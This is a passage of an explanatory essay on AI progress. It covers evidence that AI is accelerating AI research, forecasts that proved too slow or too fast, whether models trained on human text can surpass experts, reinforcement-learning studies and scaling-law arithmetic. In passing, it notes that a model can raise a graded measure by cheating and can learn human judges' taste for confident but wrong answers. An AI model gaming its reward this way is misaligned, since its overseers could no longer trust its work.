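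In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI progress can't be read as one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate once unreleased internal models are included. He accepts that someone who looks only at public models could read it that way.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself and thought other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development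 amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, without having seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Suppose better methods used to supply half of each year's progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast, because they must supply their old half plus all of the extra progress. If they used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

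Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She raises her guess to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally put the boost at about 12 times.

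Karthik Tadepalli, writing on LessWrong, thinks that this kind of reasoning gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have sped up has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

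software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

For extra labour alone to triple software progress, AI would have to multiply labour by 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4. If experiment compute also tripled, tripling labour would be enough. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This affects how long the acceleration can last, because a company has to pay for every extra chip, while better AI can help produce still better AI.

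Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its research in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, which would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, but that figure would also fit an overestimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

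### Can a weak feedback loop still carry AI past experts?

Some people expect AI to improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses any human. The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

As a simplified example, suppose every gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain one fifth as large. The gains then shrink toward zero, and their total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25 times the first gain. If each gain produced another of the same size, the total would grow without limit.

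Naam argues mainly that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources. Cotra's arithmetic partly supports him, since in her account roughly ten times the labour only doubles progress. Naam also claimed that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, counts against this. METR's doubling doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, though, because AI research can speed up for a while without the process being able to run on its own.

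He expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, so he isn't predicting a plateau either. Passing experts requires much less progress than an explosion would bring. Even if the loop is as weak as he thinks, AI will keep improving while companies add researchers and chips, and the loop will increase the progress those additions produce.

METR's result is harder to apply to judgment tasks, because it concerns well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI might be improving twice as fast on those tasks but no faster on others. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the gains should spread. AI research is full of checkable tasks, because it is easy to measure a model's error in predicting text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI can therefore become very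 good at AI research while still bad at most other work, and the methods it finds could then improve AI in general. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the measure is most of the work, because somebody has to turn a vague goal into a number that a model can't raise by cheating. This is a good objection for goals such as sound legal advice, but a weaker one for prediction error, which researchers have used successfully for years. But lower prediction error doesn't necessarily give models the expert abilities they lack, and Ruthenis doubts that it will.

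Patel concedes to the sceptics that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each) but can't be his video editor. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, much sooner than his forecast about learning on the job implied a year earlier.

### Forecasts that were too slow

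The "wall" reported in late 2024 is an example of a plateau forecast that began with a correct observation. That November, the Reuters article *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He was talking about one stage of training, but many commentators concluded that AI progress as a whole was nearing its limit. The next gains came from a different stage. In December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that by the company's figures solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%.

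In August 2025, Marcus and Newport similarly took the disappointment over GPT-5 as evidence that scaling was ceasing to work. About a year later, the best score on FrontierMath was more than three times GPT-5's.

Professional forecasters did not do better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. A Google DeepMind model did so in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). A single event doesn't refute a 2.3% forecast, but events given those odds should happen only about once in 43 times.

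AI researchers were much further off on harder mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had expected it, and Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

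By March 2026, Cotra thought her forecast for the year was too low. On 14 January she had predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours. The best model measured at the time managed about five hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12, so one more doubling in ten months would be enough to reach her year-end figure. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, so she also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. In March she guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

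Todd's errors help explain why so many people underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and AI reached 53% a year early. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so the early part of an S-curve looks like very little progress when measured in percentage points.

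The speed-up at Anthropic surprised even people close to the evidence. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Many predictions about AI have also been far too early. Seven years after his chess forecast, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

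Recent examples are easy to find too. By August 2026 AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent predictions and marked four of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

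Todd found that most company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

The best-documented forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%, though the benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall. Todd still considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and a forecast of a plateau in 2025 would have been much further from what happened.

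### What a record of failed plateau forecasts proves

None of these collections is a fair sample. AI Forecast Ledger picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions leaves out correct ones by design. Todd mostly scored questions from the past 18 months, when progress happened to be fast, so forecasters who had expected the long-run average rate were bound to underestimate it.

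There is also a logical problem. If people predict every year that AI is about to stop improving, they will be wrong every year until the year they are right. Suppose they have been wrong ten years in a row. Assume that the chance of a stop is the same every year, and that before the ten years began, any value for that chance seemed equally likely. The probability that progress lasts at least *m* more years is then

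11 / (11 + *m*).

The chance that AI progress stops within the next year is 1/12, or about 8%, and the chance that it stops within ten years is 10/21, or about 48%. So a long run of failed plateau forecasts is a good reason to doubt the next announcement that AI has stopped improving, but the odds of a plateau within a decade are still close to even.

Even this probably gives the failed forecasts too much weight, because they aren't independent. Many of the people who said AI was leveling off in 2024 and again in 2025 mistakenly judged all of AI by the returns to pretraining both times. That mistake doesn't refute other arguments for a plateau, such as the one about tacit knowledge.

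Optimists often reply that sceptics have always been able to name something models couldn't do, and that models then learned to do it. They say that anyone who predicts a plateau now should explain how the latest obstacle differs from the earlier ones, which is a fair demand. One possible answer is that the obstacles models overcame were mostly tasks whose results could be checked, and that people noticed the progress because it was easy to measure.

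The forecasts above fit that answer fairly well. Those that were much too slow were about mathematics and programming tests, while those that were too fast tended to be about whole jobs, such as reading scans for a living or joining a company's workforce. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. That could still fit the answer, since customers may pay a great deal for help with checkable work. Within two years of early 2025, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Patel still needed a human video editor.

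## Can AI trained on human work surpass the people it learned from?

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, and models that began this way have already helped to produce mathematics that nobody had managed before. Many sceptics think this training limits models, since learning to write what people would have written seems to give a model no way to do better than they do. The mathematical results leave open how models surpassed the people they learned from, and whether the same method would work in law or medicine.

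### The imitation argument

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss, which for each word is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word the author wrote).

A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often people write each word. Suppose 70% of the people who write about a medical question give the right answer and 30% repeat a myth. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very high whenever an author repeats the myth. Training lowers the average loss, so it would push the better-informed second model towards giving the myth a probability of 30%.

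So the argument runs:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its authors, whether or not they are right.
2. A model that matched them perfectly would make their mistakes as often as they do.
3. So pretraining gives a model no reason to become better than its authors.

The first two steps are correct. The third doesn't follow, because a model may need abilities that the people who wrote the text lack in order to predict what they wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a web page that lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model that reads "8,633" and has to predict what comes next must find the factors, which is much harder. Predicting text therefore doesn't get easier once a model is as clever as the people who wrote it. But although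 the task has no upper limit on difficulty, training won't necessarily produce a model that can do it. Language models don't learn to factor huge numbers this way, for example.

### Sutskever's reply

In March 2023 Patel put the imitation argument to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever replied that if the model is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person might not exist, he said, but the model could extrapolate from people who do. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict people's words well, a model has to learn what produces them, including people's thoughts and feelings and the facts they are writing about. It could then predict what someone with a different mix of traits would write.

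He added that this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". That limit makes sense because text records only what people have noticed about the world. A model that understood all of it perfectly could draw conclusions that everyone had missed, but it couldn't supply the result of an experiment that nobody had run. So extrapolation should take a model furthest in mathematics, where the answer follows from what people already know, and less far in drug development, where researchers have to test the drug on patients.

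Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that at the level where AI only predicts words, people only predict what they will sense next. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks calling AI a "predictor" settles whether it can surpass people, but it doesn't show how capable prediction will make a model.

Sutskever now puts less weight on scaling. In 2023 he told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026.

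### How averaging can beat every teacher

There is a simpler way to surpass your teachers, which needs no extrapolation. Suppose you ask five advisers a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P = 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

So the majority is right 84% of the time, although no adviser does better than 70%. With 25 such advisers, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

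Now suppose all five learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes. The majority is then right 70% of the time, the same as each one alone.

Real experts are somewhere in between. Say that on 20% of questions every adviser shares the same misconception, and on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time independently. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five is right about 79% of the time, and adding more advisers could never raise that above 80%.

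Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a language model can get this kind of gain from its training data. They say that a model transcends its teachers when

R(model) > max R(expertᵢ),

where R is the average score on some test and the maximum is over all the experts whose work the model learned from. The model has to beat the best of them, which is harder than beating the average.

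Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't surpass the best expert it learned from by imitation alone if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer. A model that reproduces the mixture of the experts' answers scores the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one. To surpass the best expert, the model has to run at a low temperature, a setting that makes it pick its most likely answer almost every time instead of choosing in proportion to the probabilities. If 60% of players would make a good move and the other 40% would blunder in various ways, a model at the normal setting blunders 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, its choice is in effect a vote among the players, so it almost always makes the good move.

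Low temperature helps only if the experts' vote is right often enough. The experts can make many errors, as long as they make different ones.

### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from the chess site Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. The models received only lists of moves and results, without the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

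| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's rating at very low temperature | Did it surpass its teachers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 | yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | yes |
| 1500 | no significant gain over 1500 | no |

By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent would expect to take about 95% of the points in a match. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where one bad move can lose the game and weak players make different mistakes from one another.

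Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to surpass its teachers because players rated 1500 are too alike. When they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, they found the least variety in the data that went up to 1500. A player rated 1000 is a bit like a player rated 1500 who makes a lot of random errors, but the mistakes of players rated 1500 aren't just random, because there are things that players at that level generally don't understand.

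This makes averaging less likely to produce AI that surpasses top specialists. Cardiologists study similar textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so they probably share more of their mistakes than amateurs do. A model trained on their work could avoid the slips of a tired doctor on a night shift, which would be valuable, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own result, which shows that a model can remove errors but not that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

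### Learning from many specialists

Experts also differ in what they know. On an exam that is half law and half medicine, a lawyer might get 90% of the law questions right and 50% of the medical ones, and a doctor the reverse, so both would score 70% overall. If lawyers write nine tenths of the text about law and doctors write the rest, and the reverse is true for medicine, then the text on each subject is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time. A model that merely matched the text would score 86% on the whole exam, higher than either expert.

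But the model would still be worse than the lawyer at law. Learning this way gives a model more breadth than any person has, and explains why a chatbot can seem superhuman to a general user and mediocre to a specialist. To beat the lawyer in her own field, the model also has to average out lawyers' errors or learn from something other than their writing.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model got nearly all the facts right. In another experiment, the experts had no specialities, and each got only 20% of the facts right. With 100 of them, the model was right more than 80% of the time. The correct answer can still be the most common one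 when most experts are wrong, if their wrong answers are scattered widely enough.

A harder test required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew together. One expert might know who founded a company, while only another knows where that founder was born. Asked where the company's founder was born, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it was right over 60% of the time. The scientific literature must contain many such unmade connections, and a system that has read most of it is well placed to find them. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the experts has.

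### Rare knowledge

Specialist knowledge is also often rare in the training text. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues took a large set of trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents relevant to each one. Models answered far better on questions with many relevant documents. When the team removed relevant documents and retrained a model, its accuracy on those questions dropped. Bigger models did better, but the researchers estimated that a model would have to be many orders of magnitude bigger to answer the rarest questions well from memory.

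This was a serious obstacle when chatbots had to answer from memory. Now a model can often search for the one article that describes a rare disease and read it before answering. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that giving models relevant documents made them depend less on what they had memorised.

Developers can also add the missing knowledge to the training data. In *Large Language Models Are General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that labs have already used nearly all the open information on the web. To make a model say sensible things about some niche in healthcare or finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, remove duplicates and bad passages, and paraphrase what is left. Ng expects rapid progress from this piecemeal work, though he thinks people generalise far better from much less text. So a lab can usually fix a particular gap in a model's knowledge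 if somebody has noticed it and thinks it is worth paying for, but small specialities may have to wait.

Search doesn't make a model an expert either, because the model still has to combine what it finds with what it knows. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using made-up biographies. The questions required both facts the model had memorized and facts in a supplied text. A model trained on worked examples got 90% right when the question's pattern was familiar, but only 18% when the question involved a kind of relationship missing from those examples. Reinforcement learning did much better on the unfamiliar questions, provided the model had first learned to recall facts and to read them from a text as separate skills.

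### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks makes a model's successful attempts more likely, without requiring it to match text that people wrote. But the model learns only from its own attempts, so it might just be getting better at things it could already do.

To find out, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p each time, then

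pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Pass@k with a high k therefore reveals solutions that a model can produce but rarely does.

A model can get better on the first measure and worse on the second. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
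|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | over 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues found roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

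Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it had solved only rarely, and found a valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the model could solve, but it requires a stronger model to exist first.

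Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that reinforcement learning adds less than its scores suggest, but it doesn't show a ceiling at human level. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is of little use if nobody can pick out the right attempt. If training makes it succeed nine times out of ten, it may go from worse than an expert to better than one without gaining any ability that Yue and colleagues would count as new. The limit they describe is the best the original model can do in a great many attempts, which need not match what people can do.

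### ProRL and the newest studies

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA replied that most reinforcement learning had stopped too early. Their method, ProRL, trains models for thousands of steps, and according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), it showed that reasoning can keep improving for that long. The researchers also argued that earlier studies had concentrated on subjects the original models already knew well, such as mathematics, and that reinforcement learning could add much more in other subjects.

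Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested this question by question, allowing up to thousands of attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the original model had solved at least once. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the original model 12%, yet both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL did keep its lead on a few kinds of puzzle however many attempts the researchers allowed. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, as the ProRL team had predicted, but so were most of the losses. Several NVIDIA researchers worked on this study, so it's hard to dismiss as hostile to ProRL.

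ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted its progress by letting the model make 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. The formula for pass@k shows why this can help. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 16 attempts produce at least one success only 1.6% of the time, while 512 do so 40% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, even 512 attempts almost never produce a success.

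When every attempt fails, a common training method learns nothing at all. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this with the formula that decides how strongly to encourage each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The problems that a model most needs to learn from are the ones that teach it nothing.

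Cai and colleagues got around this with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. The teacher supplied worked solutions to about twenty of them, and reinforcement learning followed. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But no teacher can supply a worked solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

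Qu argued in *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined them.

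After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, but the third rose to 48%. According to the training records, that model had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before training, and those few successes were enough for it to learn from. One of the two models that had scored zero also improved after Qu showed it 100 worked combinations. It then solved 6% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 45% after, and its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%. So reinforcement learning can greatly extend what a model can do, as long as the model already succeeds occasionally.

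Other experiments suggest that models trained on easier combinations can learn to solve harder ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models were trained on problems made by joining two others, then tested on problems made by joining three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, against 40% for one trained on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that models trained to reach a target number by arithmetic could later handle more numbers and new forms of expression, though some forms stayed difficult.

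All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the tasks are mostly puzzles and school mathematics. But the results suggest why AI could advance so far in mathematics without a teacher who knew the answers. Mastering slightly easier problems brings harder ones within a model's reach, and labs can run an enormous number of attempts. The results also suggest that AI is at a double disadvantage in rare specialities, because it has read less about them and therefore learns less from practice. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially scarce where a model has had little exposure to a field.

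### Why an automatic check removes the human cap

In the earlier example, 30% of authors get a medical question wrong. Pretraining penalizes a model for answering correctly more often than they do. Training with a reliable check rewards every correct answer, even if every author was wrong. For example, a program that verifies proofs will accept a valid proof whether it comes from a textbook or uses an argument no mathematician has thought of.

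Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the factors of 8,633, even if they couldn't have found them. So the people who set up the training don't need to know how to solve the problems, just as Deep Blue's builders didn't need to beat Kasparov. Go fits this best, because a Go program can also generate as many games as its training requires. Mathematics with a proof checker fits almost as well. Programming fits less well, because a program can pass all its tests and still be badly designed.

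With a reliable check, then, the remaining limits are whether the model ever happens to produce a right answer and how much computing power its developer will pay for. Neither depends on how good people are at the task.

### Why a cap may return when people judge

For work that no program can grade, developers usually rely on people's opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which people say which answers they prefer, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The language model therefore learns to produce work that people would approve of.

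Suppose a judge compares two answers and picks the better one with probability q. If the chosen answer gets +1 and the rejected one gets −1, the better answer's average score is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

A judge who is right 80% of the time gives the better answer an average score of 0.6, which is a clear signal. As the answers improve, the judge finds it harder to tell them apart. When the judge is right only half the time, the average score is zero and training can no longer improve the model, just as when every attempt at a mathematics problem fails. If judges tend to prefer a confident, well-written legal opinion to a correct one, they are right less than half the time and training makes the model worse.

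More judges can help for the same reason that more advisers do. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises q to 84%. But if they make the same errors because they all like confident prose, voting doesn't raise q, and the model learns their taste.

This cap is higher than it may seem, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Many readers can tell a great novel from a good one but couldn't write either. A model trained on experts' judgments could therefore write better legal opinions than those experts do. It would level off around the point where they can no longer tell which work is better, which may be well above the typical professional and not far above the best. AI still trails experts in much of this work, so the cap is mostly a prediction for now.

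*SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a bottleneck and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. This avoids the need for an answer key, but it could reward a well-structured argument that is wrong.

Models can also be graded against real outcomes, as when a biopsy shows whether a scan was read correctly, often within days. But it may take five years to find out whether a treatment prolonged patients' lives, and a model that learns from such results will learn slowly however fast its chips are. In business strategy, a company may never find out whether it chose the better plan, because it can't see how the other would have done. There, human opinion may remain the main source of reward for a long time, and the case for a ceiling near the level of the best experts is strongest.

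## Are data, computing power and money for training running short?

Even a training method that isn't limited to human ability needs data, computing power and money. Some people expect AI to level off because these are running short. They are right that each further cut in a model's prediction error takes many times the resources of the one before.

### What lower prediction error costs

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted a scaling law to the results:

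L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where

- L is the loss, averaged over every token the model has to predict
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- D is the number of tokens in the training text
- A and B are constants that set the size of the two error terms
- a and b are exponents that set how fast those terms shrink
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text.

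Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model they built with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The last two terms add up to about 0.25. This is the reducible error, the part that more resources can remove. A developer can halve it by halving both terms, which takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times the parameters and 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times the text. Training takes computing power in proportion to N × D, so the computing power needed rises by a factor of about 90. Halving the reducible error again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,000 in all.

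Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2024 and concluded that the original fit was inaccurate. Their exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, lower the increase in computing power needed to halve the reducible error to a factor of about 50. They also lower the increase in text needed from a factor of twelve to less than seven, so a shortage of text would do less harm than the original figures suggest.

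### Why the floor is not human level

Models were already better than people at predicting text by 2022, so E does not mark human-level prediction. That year, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in passages of web text. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not have done an accountant's job.

E measures how unpredictable the text itself is. Nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give a character, however well they understand novels. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, which means it would give the actual next token a typical probability of only e^(−1.69), or 18%.

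Prediction error, or loss, is also a poor measure of ability at a job, because a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in expertise. Suppose a hospital letter has 500 words and one of them is the diagnosis. If a model raises the probability it gives that word from 10% to 90%, its loss on the word falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but its average loss over the letter falls by only 0.004. The model could lower its loss much more by getting better at predicting the hospital's standard phrases, which wouldn't help a patient.

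The formula describes diminishing returns in loss, but nobody has a formula that converts loss into skill at medicine or law, which weakens the argument from cost.

### How much text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can reuse it. Their 90% interval ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

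Labs don't publish how much text they use, but it can be roughly checked against the computing used, since training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With 10²⁶ operations, a model with a trillion parameters can process about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion can process about 170 trillion. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the ones used count.) In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Unless those models are quite small, they can't have needed most of the 300 trillion tokens. Good text on a particular subject may still be scarce.

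What would happen if the text did run out? If D stays at 300 trillion and N grows without limit, the original formula gives

L → 1.69 + 410.7/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.04.

No model trained in this way could get a loss below this ceiling, but the reducible error remaining there is only about a seventh of Chinchilla's. The calculation is rough because it extrapolates a formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

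Developers can work around the shortage of new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, though further repeats help less and less. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text written by models. In mathematics, they can have a model generate a million solutions and use a checker to keep the correct ones.

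Synthetic data is riskier without a checker. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output get worse, losing rare material first. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents this. But if a model is wrong about a rare disease, having it write more about that disease will only repeat the mistake.

### The case that returns are weakening

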